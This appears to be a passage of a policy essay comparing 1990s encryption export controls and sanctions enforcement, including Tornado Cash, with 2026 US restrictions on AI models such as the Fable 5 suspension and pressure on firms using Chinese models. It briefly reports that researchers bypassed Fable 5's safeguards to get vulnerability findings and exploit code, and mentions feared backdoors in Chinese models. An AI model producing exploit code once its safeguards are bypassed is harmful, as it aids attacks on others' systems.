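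The bargain ended before its two years were up. In September 1998 the administration allowed companies to export 56-bit products much more freely. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that it also retreated from the key-recovery requirements. Diffie and Landau call the concession a classic case of "too little, too late". By the time it was made, the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key in under three days, and customers had come to expect 128 bits.

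### Software without a sales department

The government had far less control over people who gave their software away. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated whether Zimmermann had broken the export law, and in early 1996 prosecutors closed the case without explaining why.

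Diffie and Landau suspect that this was partly because MIT Press had published PGP's complete source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Source code is the text that programmers write and that a computer converts into a working program. The government did not contest the implied claim that the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, covered the book, but it maintained that the same code needed a licence in electronic form. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version of PGP and rebuilt the software, so a strong American encryption program left the country lawfully on paper.

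Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the distinction in court. He wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program electronically and argued that requiring a licence for this violated the First Amendment. The district court agreed, and so did a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government announced new export rules and asked the court to treat the dispute as moot. Diffie and Landau think that officials were relieved to avoid a decision from the Supreme Court.

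The council also listed several lawful ways for companies to get around the rules. An American firm could sell the source code of a product without encryption to a friendly foreign firm, which could add the encryption and sell the product from a country with looser controls. A foreign company could buy an American one along with its products. RSA announced a partnership with the Chinese government, whose scientists would develop new encryption software.

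None of this changed what Netscape or Microsoft shipped. PGP was a separate program that users had to find, install and learn, and it had no telephone support. The council judged that companies, which bought most software, were unlikely to rely on a product without a reputable vendor behind it. Throughout the 1990s, people who cared enough about secrecy could get strong encryption, while everyone else used whatever encryption came with their browser.

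### Counting foreign products

American software companies argued that the controls were pointless because foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues, at George Washington University and a commercial security laboratory, counted foreign encryption products. By May 1999 they had found 805 from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms, meaning ones with longer keys than DES. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

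The count updated an earlier survey by Trusted Information Systems. The firm had brochures for more than 800 American and foreign products but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. The council found serious weaknesses from the brochures alone, such as a British program that accepted a one-character key. American stand-alone products were not clearly better. But the Commerce Department and the NSA had found no foreign general-purpose software, such as a word processor or a browser, with encryption built in. In 1996, foreign customers could therefore buy separate encryption programs from many countries, but anyone who wanted encryption inside everyday software still depended on American companies.

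By 1999, the US limit on exported encryption had created business for European companies such as Brokat and Baltimore Technologies. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, began by selling banks stronger encryption than the exported versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers offered. The President's Export Council subcommittee credited it with half of the European internet banking market, although encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a program that routed traffic from a weak export browser through its own 128-bit encryption.

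Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the 1999 survey during a later argument over whether governments should require back doors. They found 865 products from 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States. About a third of the foreign products were open source. Schneier and colleagues asked blog readers for product names and searched app stores and code repositories, and treat the total as a lower bound. Very few of the 1999 products were still on the list.

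Some of the projects could also move. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted calls and messages, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland in 2014. When the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it that year, at least three projects, in France, Germany and Tanzania, continued developing its code.

Both surveys establish that a determined user could get strong encryption without an American supplier. Schneier and colleagues take the 1999 survey as proof that the export controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world, but a count of products can't prove this. It doesn't measure how many people used them, and nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls.

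### The end of the controls

In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. Before Congress could pass it, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced on 16 September that the government would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau see this as a capitulation that let the executive branch keep control of the rules. They also cite demand from internet commerce, the growth of open-source software, and the armed forces' wish to buy ordinary commercial products with good security as reasons for the change.

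After the regulations of 14 January 2000, key length hardly mattered. A company could export a retail product, meaning one sold widely, in large volume and without customisation, after a one-time review that was supposed to take 30 days. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the controls that remained: a review before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, militaries and "nations of concern". Those buyers were the main targets of American interception, so the government kept the part of the system it valued most.

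### Fifteen years later

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on a method of encryption. Engineers designed the protocols for this, SSL and later TLS, in the 1990s. They included deliberately weak "export" options so that products inside and outside the United States could connect to each other. Hardly anybody needed those options after 2000, but many servers kept accepting them.

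On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which Karthikeyan Bhargavan of INRIA and colleagues had discovered. An attacker between a browser and a website changes the browser's opening message so that the server responds as if to an export product, with a 512-bit RSA key. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted this weak key even though they had not requested one. (RSA keys must be much longer than the keys in the table above because an attacker breaks them by factoring a large number, not by trying every value.) According to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), anyone could factor a 512-bit key on rented computers for about $100 and then impersonate the website.

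Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet every day to see which servers were exposed. On the day of the announcement, 36.7 percent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted export-grade RSA keys. The share was 26.3 percent among all secure web servers and 9.6 percent among those at the million most popular domain names. Among servers with trusted certificates, it fell to 6.5 percent within a week and was 1.8 percent a year later. Operators could drop the option so quickly because almost none of their visitors used it.

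A second attack, Logjam, exploited the export limit on Diffie-Hellman, another method of agreeing keys, which relies on a large prime number. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) found that 8.4 percent of the million most popular sites still accepted 512-bit primes. After a week of computation for one prime, it took the researchers about a minute to break any connection that used it. Of the vulnerable sites, 82 percent used the same prime. The developers of Apache, a widely used web server program, had written that prime into their software in 2005, five years after the export rules stopped requiring primes that short.

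These figures count exposed servers and don't show how much traffic anyone intercepted. Adrian blames the regulations and argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted them before engineers finished the protocol. The regulations did create the weak options, but software developers and server operators kept them for fifteen years after the law changed, when they could have switched them off in an afternoon. Researchers disclosed a third attack, DROWN, in March 2016. It relied on a 1995 version of SSL that still had 40-bit export options, and it threatened 33 percent of all secure web servers.

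### Did the controls work?

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judged that they had successfully held back encryption for forty of their fifty years. The council, writing in 1996, also found that the controls had slowed the use of cryptography around the world. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, few foreign firms offered everyday software with encryption built in, and the controls clearly limited what American companies sold abroad. But the major powers designed their own ciphers and would not have relied on exported products such as browsers.

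Even the limit to weak keys made sense for the NSA. The agency's equipment had a fraction of a second to identify messages worth recording, which it could not do if they were encrypted, even weakly. While few people used encryption, encrypted messages also stood out as interesting. The agency therefore gained most from keeping encryption out of ordinary products, and a limit that discouraged companies from including it did that better than one that only restricted its strength.

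It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. The council noted that Americans could lawfully buy strong encryption but rarely used it either, which it attributed to both indifference and the export rules. Indifference seems to have mattered a good deal. In August 2000, after the government had lifted most of the limits, Diffie and Landau wrote that people still encrypted only a minuscule share of the world's communications, and they blamed technical difficulty and weak demand as well as politics. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in mass-market software by several years, roughly from the 1992 deal to 2000, and had little effect on anyone determined to have it.

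### From browsers to AI models

The 1990s export controls suggest that a rule covering part of a company's market can change its whole product, as the DeepSeek order might for a software vendor with some federal customers. But Netscape and its peers had about half their sales at stake. A vendor that earns 5 percent of its revenue from federal agencies has much less reason to change its whole product for them, and it could keep two versions or give up the federal business.

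The government also had much more leverage then, because American companies dominated the world market and needed its permission to export. It has no such leverage over the makers of Kimi and DeepSeek.

Users of AI models also differ from browser users in 1996, most of whom didn't know whether their browser used 40-bit or 128-bit encryption. The controls depended on their not caring. A company that runs a Chinese model has usually chosen it to save money and sees the saving on its monthly bill. But switching to an American model would only cost it money, whereas a foreign customer in 1996 who wanted a browser with strong encryption built in had almost no alternatives.

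The FREAK and Logjam attacks have no close equivalent among restrictions on AI models. Export-grade keys lasted because computers on both sides of a connection had to support a common method, while a company can replace one model with another on its own. The closest equivalent would be a list of approved models that a compliance department never updates after the government withdraws its warning.

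The software in the two cases also differs in size. PGP was small enough for MIT Press to print in a book and for any home computer to run. Kimi K3 is too big for most companies' own machines, so its users mostly need a cloud provider, which officials can find and question. Smaller open-weight models run on a single workstation, so with those officials are in much the same position as the prosecutors who investigated Zimmermann.

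## What does sanctions compliance show about how companies react?

Under the cryptography rules, companies had to ask permission before they exported. Under sanctions, a company can sell without asking first, but it is liable if a customer turns out to be blocked by the US Treasury, even if it did not know. This rule is called strict liability. Each company has to decide how carefully to check its customers and whom to turn away, and many turn away more people than the law requires. Restricting access to foreign AI models by putting pressure on companies depends on them reacting in the same way.

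### Checking the customer

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the sanctions. Some cover nearly all dealings with a place, such as Cuba, Iran or North Korea. Others block people and companies that OFAC names on a public list. Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum penalty for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. The maximum normally rises every year with inflation. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* explains that the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown prevented the statistics agency from publishing the price index for October 2025.

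Few companies pay close to the maximum penalty. OFAC starts from a base penalty that depends on how serious the case is and whether the company reported itself. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and sanctions penalties increased* sets out the formula. In an ordinary case, the base is half the value of the transaction if the company reported itself. If it did not, the base comes from a schedule, which counts any transaction worth less than $1,000 as $1,000. In a case that OFAC calls egregious, the base is the legal maximum, or half of that if the company reported itself.

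To avoid these penalties, companies screen their customers. Software compares each name and address with OFAC's list and flags close matches. An employee then checks whether each flagged customer is the listed person or just has the same name. The list changes often, so companies also have to rescreen existing customers.

Some blocked companies are not on the list, because the block also covers companies at least half owned by blocked persons (the 50 percent rule). Blocked owners' shares are added together, so a shipping firm is blocked if two blocked people each own a quarter of it. OFAC does not publish the names of all such firms, so a careful company has to research its customers' owners or buy the information.

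To comply with sanctions on a whole country or region, companies usually check users' internet protocol (IP) addresses, the numbers that identify their connections and usually reveal the country. Blocking by IP address is inexpensive and automatic. People can get around it with a virtual private network, which relays their traffic through a computer elsewhere, but OFAC still expects companies to do it. Steptoe's *OFAC announces second enforcement action targeting a digital asset company* lists Amazon, Toronto-Dominion Bank and Standard Chartered among the companies OFAC has faulted at least partly for not blocking users this way.

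### What the Treasury punishes

In 2023 Microsoft paid OFAC $2,980,265.86 for 1,339 apparent violations of the sanctions on Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia, according to OFAC's notice. Most involved blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea. Microsoft often sold through resellers that did not tell it who the final customer was, and JD Supra reports that some employees of its Russian subsidiary appear to have deliberately hidden customers' identities from other Microsoft offices. The legal maximum penalty was $404.6 million. According to WTTL's *Microsoft Settles with OFAC and BIS for Violations*, the base penalty was just under $6 million because Microsoft had reported itself and OFAC did not consider the case egregious, and OFAC then halved that amount.

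ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange, settled for $750,000 in September 2025. WorldECR (2025) reports that the exchange handled 17,183 transactions, worth $12.57 million, for users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. It had their IP addresses but no programme to screen them. The settlement was only about 6% of the value of the forbidden transactions, perhaps partly because the exchange had closed in 2021.

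BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for shops, paid a far larger penalty in proportion to its forbidden business. It too had users' locations and did not use them. OFAC valued the forbidden business at only about $129,000, but BitPay paid $507,375 in 2021, nearly four times as much. The penalty was so large because the business consisted of more than 2,000 small payments, and OFAC's penalty schedule counts each one as at least $1,000. A service that charges small sums many times, as most AI services do, can therefore face a penalty that is large relative to its revenue.

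A company can also be liable for helping people use software that runs on their own devices. In December 2025 Exodus, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, agreed to pay $3,103,360 for 254 apparent violations. According to DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026), the wallet is non-custodial, meaning Exodus never holds its users' money. The apparent violations involved customer support for people in Iran, which in some cases helped them reach outside exchanges through the wallet (OFAC, 2025).

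### Why companies refuse lawful customers

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a customer pays a cloud company $200 a month, of which $50 is profit, so the company makes $600 a year from the account. Its screening software flags the customer's name as close to one on OFAC's list. A proper check, with identity documents and an hour of a lawyer's time, would cost $1,000. Even if the customer is innocent, the company would lose $400 in the first year by checking and then keeping the account.

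Suppose instead that the company keeps the customer without checking. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that this is the blocked person and a 1 in 10 chance that OFAC would find out, the combined risk is 1 in 1,000. In an ordinary case, twelve monthly payments of $200 would bring a base penalty of $12,000, so the expected cost is only $12 and keeping the customer looks worthwhile. But OFAC might call the case egregious because the company ignored a warning from its own software. The base penalty would then be twelve times $377,700, or about $4.5 million, and the expected cost would be about $4,500.

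The company would be better off closing the account if it thinks there is more than about a 13 percent chance that OFAC would take the harsher view. That threshold leaves out legal bills and the risk that the company's own bank would drop it. On these figures, 99 of every 100 customers it turned away would have been lawful. This is over-compliance, which means refusing lawful business because checking it, or making a mistake about it, costs more than the business earns. The company would run the $1,000 check on a customer worth $60,000 a year, so over-compliance mainly affects small customers.

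Banks sometimes refuse business that sanctions allow. In a 2015 World Bank survey of regulators and banks, three-quarters of the large international banks reported a decline in the accounts they held for banks in other countries, and Caribbean countries were among the worst affected. Sanctions explain only part of that decline, because the banks cited low profits as well as the cost of compliance, and much of that cost came from money-laundering rules. The evidence from Iran is more direct. American sanctions on Iran exempt food and medicine, but the campaign group Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that banks often refused to handle payments for them.

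### GitHub in 2019

In July 2019 GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Crimea and other places under American sanctions. Users there could still reach public projects but lost access to their private ones and to paid services. *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community* reports that GitHub identified them by IP address and payment history. One affected user was Shahin Sorkh, a student and developer in Iran, whose blog post about programming there disappeared from GitHub on 25 July. Another complained of being treated like someone developing nuclear weapons, according to Al Jazeera's *Locked out*.

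Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that the company had tried to do "no more than what is required by the law", as GeekWire reported. This seems broadly true, because GitHub needed a Treasury licence to serve Iranian developers in full. It applied for one, and after about two years the Treasury granted it in January 2021, and GitHub restored its full service in Iran. The government was therefore willing to let GitHub serve these users, but most companies with a few unprofitable customers in Iran would not spend two years seeking a licence.

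To comply with sanctions, GitHub restricted users based on where they lived and connected from, which an IP address roughly shows. It did not restrict Iranians living in Germany on the basis of their nationality. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic an order that depended on people's nationality, which an IP address does not show.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations working on cybersecurity. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, and its licence requirement for foreign nationals covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that evening but left its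 older ones running, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Administration officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of what followed. The officials said the company had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, but anyone can test the claim because Anthropic named the models.

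The order took effect immediately, which left no time to sort users by nationality. A business account may cover thousands of employees, and the developer cannot see who is typing. Checking passports would not have settled every case, because export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. Serving one Canadian engineer in Seattle could have been a violation. As in the cloud company's case, refusing everybody was easier than checking, although Anthropic had to give up its best products to do so. The order also affected Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to consider whether they needed their own nationality controls for staff who use AI.

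Anthropic complied although the order had a doubtful legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the software itself, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign person in the world. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside.

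On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

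DW reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. It also trained a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, accepting that the filter would block more harmless requests in ordinary coding. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models so that officials could test them before release.

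Another developer limited its next model's release without being ordered to. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown does not name the company, but *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) identifies a model under such restrictions as OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government, so OpenAI might have agreed anyway. Seeing a competitor lose its best product in one evening may also have influenced its decision.

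### How the market responded

Foreign developers used the shutdown to advertise. On 13 June Zhipu, already on the Entity List, began offering its GLM-5.2 model to subscribers. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat this as the open release, but Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, says the weights were published on 16 June. The model's Hugging Face page advertised "no regional limits, technical access without borders". Zhipu's shares rose more than 30 percent in Hong Kong on the Monday after the order, according to Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana offered one that it said carried no risk of export controls.

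Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but developers cannot train a large model in a day. A New Stack article that Kapook copies points out that nobody built these models in response to the order. The article also says Zhipu timed its launch for 5:21 p.m. Moonshot released Kimi K2.7-Code on the same day as the order, which can only have been chance.

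Weekly use of Chinese models on the OpenRouter marketplace reached 25 trillion tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) at the end of June, more than double the figure for late May and 78 percent above that for American models. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, reprinted from Nikkei Asia, links the growth to the order. But OpenRouter's figures cover users everywhere, not just American firms, and Chinese models had already overtaken American ones several times since February. They were also much cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million tokens of output from most of the companies hosting it, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi that month, giving cost as its reason. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that this and other steps had cut its AI spending nearly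 in half.

Spending data from American businesses suggest a smaller change. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. Among Ramp's customers buying AI, 6.1 percent paid for a platform that serves open-source and Chinese models in July, up from 4.5 percent in January. Such platforms also offer American models, so the share using Chinese ones was presumably lower. Most of the June surge on OpenRouter therefore probably came from developers and startups, and price and a good new model probably contributed at least as much as the order.

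The shutdown did change how a cautious company compares Chinese and American models. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from outside the United States until Washington explained how it decides which American ones to restrict. A bank that gives up a Chinese model to avoid trouble with its regulator needs to know its American replacement will still be available next month. In June 2026 it could not be sure, because Washington had shown it could cut off an American model on a Friday evening without explanation.

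### Software with no company to press

The Treasury tried to sanction a piece of software itself in August 2022. Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together. Anyone can see every payment on the ledger. To hide one, a user deposits a fixed amount of currency, such as one ether, into a common pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. The more people have money in the pool, the harder it is to match withdrawals to deposits. The Treasury said that criminals, including the North Korean hackers who stole over $600 million from the Ronin network in 2022, had used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. But the developers had given up their power to change the programs in 2020, so nobody could switch them off.

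Companies connected to the software reacted at once. Its main websites went offline, and some exchanges began refusing payments linked to it. GitHub removed its code and suspended its developers' accounts. The next month, the Treasury explained that Americans were free to copy, publish and discuss the code, and GitHub put it back.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured use of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash up to December 2023. The average number of weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 afterwards, and withdrawals fell from 1,093 to 341, a combined drop of 72 percent. The number of new addresses making deposits fell by about three-quarters. Some use would have continued even if every American had obeyed, since most foreigners were free to carry on. The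 ledger does not record nationality, so it cannot show how much of the remaining use was by Americans.

However, after many users withdrew their money in August 2022, those who remained gradually deposited more than they withdrew. By the end of the study, the pools for deposits of 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more on average than before the sanctions, while the pool for deposits of 100 ether, which had held most of the money, still held less. The averages before the sanctions include Tornado Cash's first months, when the pools were nearly empty, so they make the recovery look a little stronger than it was. Even so, Brownworth and colleagues found pools near or above their earlier peaks and concluded that the service still worked for its users. Axios' *Sanctions have slowed Tornado Cash, but usage is rising* (August 2024) described the first two years as mixed.

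The study also tracked whether the people who run Ethereum helped to enforce the sanctions. On Ethereum, builders gather payments into blocks and proposers choose which block to add to the ledger, so either can exclude Tornado Cash payments. Most large builders included them for the first year, while users were challenging the sanctions in court and it was unclear whether merely including a payment broke the law. On 17 August 2023 a federal judge in Texas ruled for the Treasury, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash payments. A single company, Titan Builder, included nearly all the payments that still went through.

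Blocks with Tornado Cash payments paid fees 15 to 23 percent lower than others, so the builders and proposers who kept handling them did not do it for the money. The two largest proposers, which added about 40 percent of all blocks, accepted these blocks throughout. In a follow-up, Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) reports that individual proposers hardly changed their position, which suggests they acted more on conviction than on calculation. They could easily have refused, since some proposers accepted only blocks without Tornado Cash payments from the beginning.

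The Treasury then lost on appeal in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. On 26 November 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions statute lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges reasoned that the programs were not property because nobody could own a program that no one can alter or keep others from using. They also rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were a contract or a service. They accepted that North Korean money laundering was a serious problem, but left it to Congress to update the 1977 law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

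Prosecutors could still charge the people who developed the software. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on a charge of conspiring to violate sanctions.

### What carries over to a foreign model

Pressure on companies can sharply reduce the use of software that a government can't remove. Tornado Cash lost 72 percent of its traffic after its websites and some exchanges withdrew, and a Chinese model would probably lose many casual users in the same way if American clouds stopped offering it. But Tornado Cash also hides its users less well as people leave, and every payment still has to pass through block builders and proposers. A model that a company runs on its own machines has neither problem, so the same pressure would probably reduce its use by less than 72 percent.

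Most of the Ethereum builders carried on while the law was unclear and stopped once a judge had made it clearer, which does not fit Ball's forecast of vague bulletins and warnings. Banks tend to stop when the law is unclear, because they answer to supervisors and could lose valuable licences. The builders had no supervisors or licences, and some of them believed in keeping Ethereum open to everyone. If startups react to warnings about Chinese models as the builders did, only a binding rule will make them stop using those models.

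The over-compliance example also applies to AI models, except that the company gives up savings on its AI bills instead of profit from a customer. A company that saves a few hundred dollars a month with a Chinese model will drop it if keeping it requires a legal memo. Coinbase's savings could pay for a whole legal team. The companies that use these models most therefore have the most reason to check what the law says, and they would find that it permits a lot.

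Sanctions compliance involves screening people, whereas a ban on a model would require companies to screen software. This is easy for a cloud provider, which knows what it hosts and doesn't need to check passports or IP addresses, but much harder for a company buying finished products. The 50 percent rule gives compliance departments a number to look for in ownership records, but there is no similar measure of how much of a Qwen model is still Chinese after an American firm has trained it on its own data.

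The Fifth Circuit's reasoning might not protect a sanctioned developer's weights either. The judges relied on the fact that nobody could own Tornado Cash's programs or stop others from using them. Moonshot and Alibaba publish their models under licences, which imply ownership, so a court could find that they still have an interest in the file. The Treasury's 2022 guidance on Tornado Cash supports the opposite conclusion, since it let Americans copy and publish code written for a blocked service. Exodus shows that an American company could still be liable for helping a blocked developer's customers use a model, even if anyone could lawfully download the file.

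## Does informal pressure change what companies use?

Most of the Ethereum builders dropped Tornado Cash only after a judge had ruled. American companies that used Chinese AI models in 2026 faced no court ruling and, unless they sold to the government, no binding order. They got letters from members of Congress, threats of sanctions against their suppliers and a security advisory. Americans call it jawboning when officials press private companies to act without issuing an order. It is hard to tell whether the pressure changed what companies use, because the campaign lasted about seven months and only three companies' responses are publicly known in any detail. They are Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

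### From April to November

On 29 April two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee, announced a joint investigation and wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere. Both companies' use of Chinese models was already public. Airbnb had said it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", and press reports had linked the Composer 2 model in Anysphere's Cursor to Moonshot. The chairmen asked for information and did not tell either company to stop using a model, but their letters were accusatory. They told Airbnb that relying on Chinese AI was "not a neutral commercial decision but a national security choice", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). They also cited estimates that Chinese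 models' share of the world's AI workloads had risen from 1 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent a year later.

The campaign widened in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 20 July Axios reported that the administration planned to use procurement rules, threats and publicity. Some opponents of such measures in 2025, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and officials worried about national security had become more vocal. A source told Axios that the government wanted to draw attention to possible backdoors in Chinese models and to encourage American open ones.

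The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government could impose sanctions if it found that foreign models were "stealing from US companies", according to Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026). Later that week he wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that copied American models covertly and on an industrial scale. Both threats were against Chinese developers rather than the American companies that use their models, although those companies would have to deal with the consequences. That same week, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the White House defended open models, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, praised legitimate distillation as vital to them.

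Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted the government to go beyond threats. In a letter of 29 July to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, Cotton (2026) asked for a government-wide ban on contractors using Chinese models. This would have been much broader than the DeepSeek order of five days earlier, which named one developer. Cotton argued that a ban would also send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives". He named Airbnb, Cursor and Microsoft as companies that used or were considering Chinese models, and wrote that large defence contractors used Cursor to write software for the Pentagon.

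Two days later the House chairmen wrote to DoorDash in a milder tone. They accepted that companies might choose Chinese models for "competitive capabilities, lower costs, greater customization", and proposed safeguards for sensitive uses and better American alternatives (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described its discussions with Airbnb and Anysphere since April as "productive". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted Chinese experts who called the letter politically driven and expected it to raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026).

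In August the White House finished a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It gave companies some reassurance by expressly disclaiming any restriction on open models that are already out. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, who said that restricting Chinese models was "an access and procurement fight" that officials were still negotiating separately. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so companies had to rely on press reports of its contents.

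On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory assessing that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale distillation campaigns against American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). In 2025 officials had stopped a proposed advisory that would have discouraged American companies from using Chinese models. The findings the House chairmen cite from the 2026 advisory concern how the developers got their training data. A compliance officer could conclude from them that sanctions on the developers had become more likely, but they are of little help in deciding whether a copy of Qwen on an American server is safe.

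Congress was meanwhile advancing a bill that would similarly both promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The investigation ended on 20 November with a 50-page report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, and a classified annex, as the House Select Committee on China announced in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and the riskiest functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process. They also want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, so that buyers can see where they came from. None of the recommendations that news accounts describe would bar Airbnb from using Qwen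 to answer its guests, the use that started the investigation.

### What the three companies did

All three companies handed over documents and briefed the committees' staff. Airbnb told them that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. When the investigation began, Moolenaar warned that Chinese companies could pass data collected from Airbnb to the Chinese government. By November the committees accepted that user data was much less likely to go straight to China when the models ran on American servers, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. Airbnb had no agreement with any Chinese developer and had not paid one.

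DoorDash was in the same position, with many more models. Its engineers had downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 families of these models in a "non-trivial" way, defined as at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. The total was at least $125,000 and could be much larger, but that minimum is small for a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months. It could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

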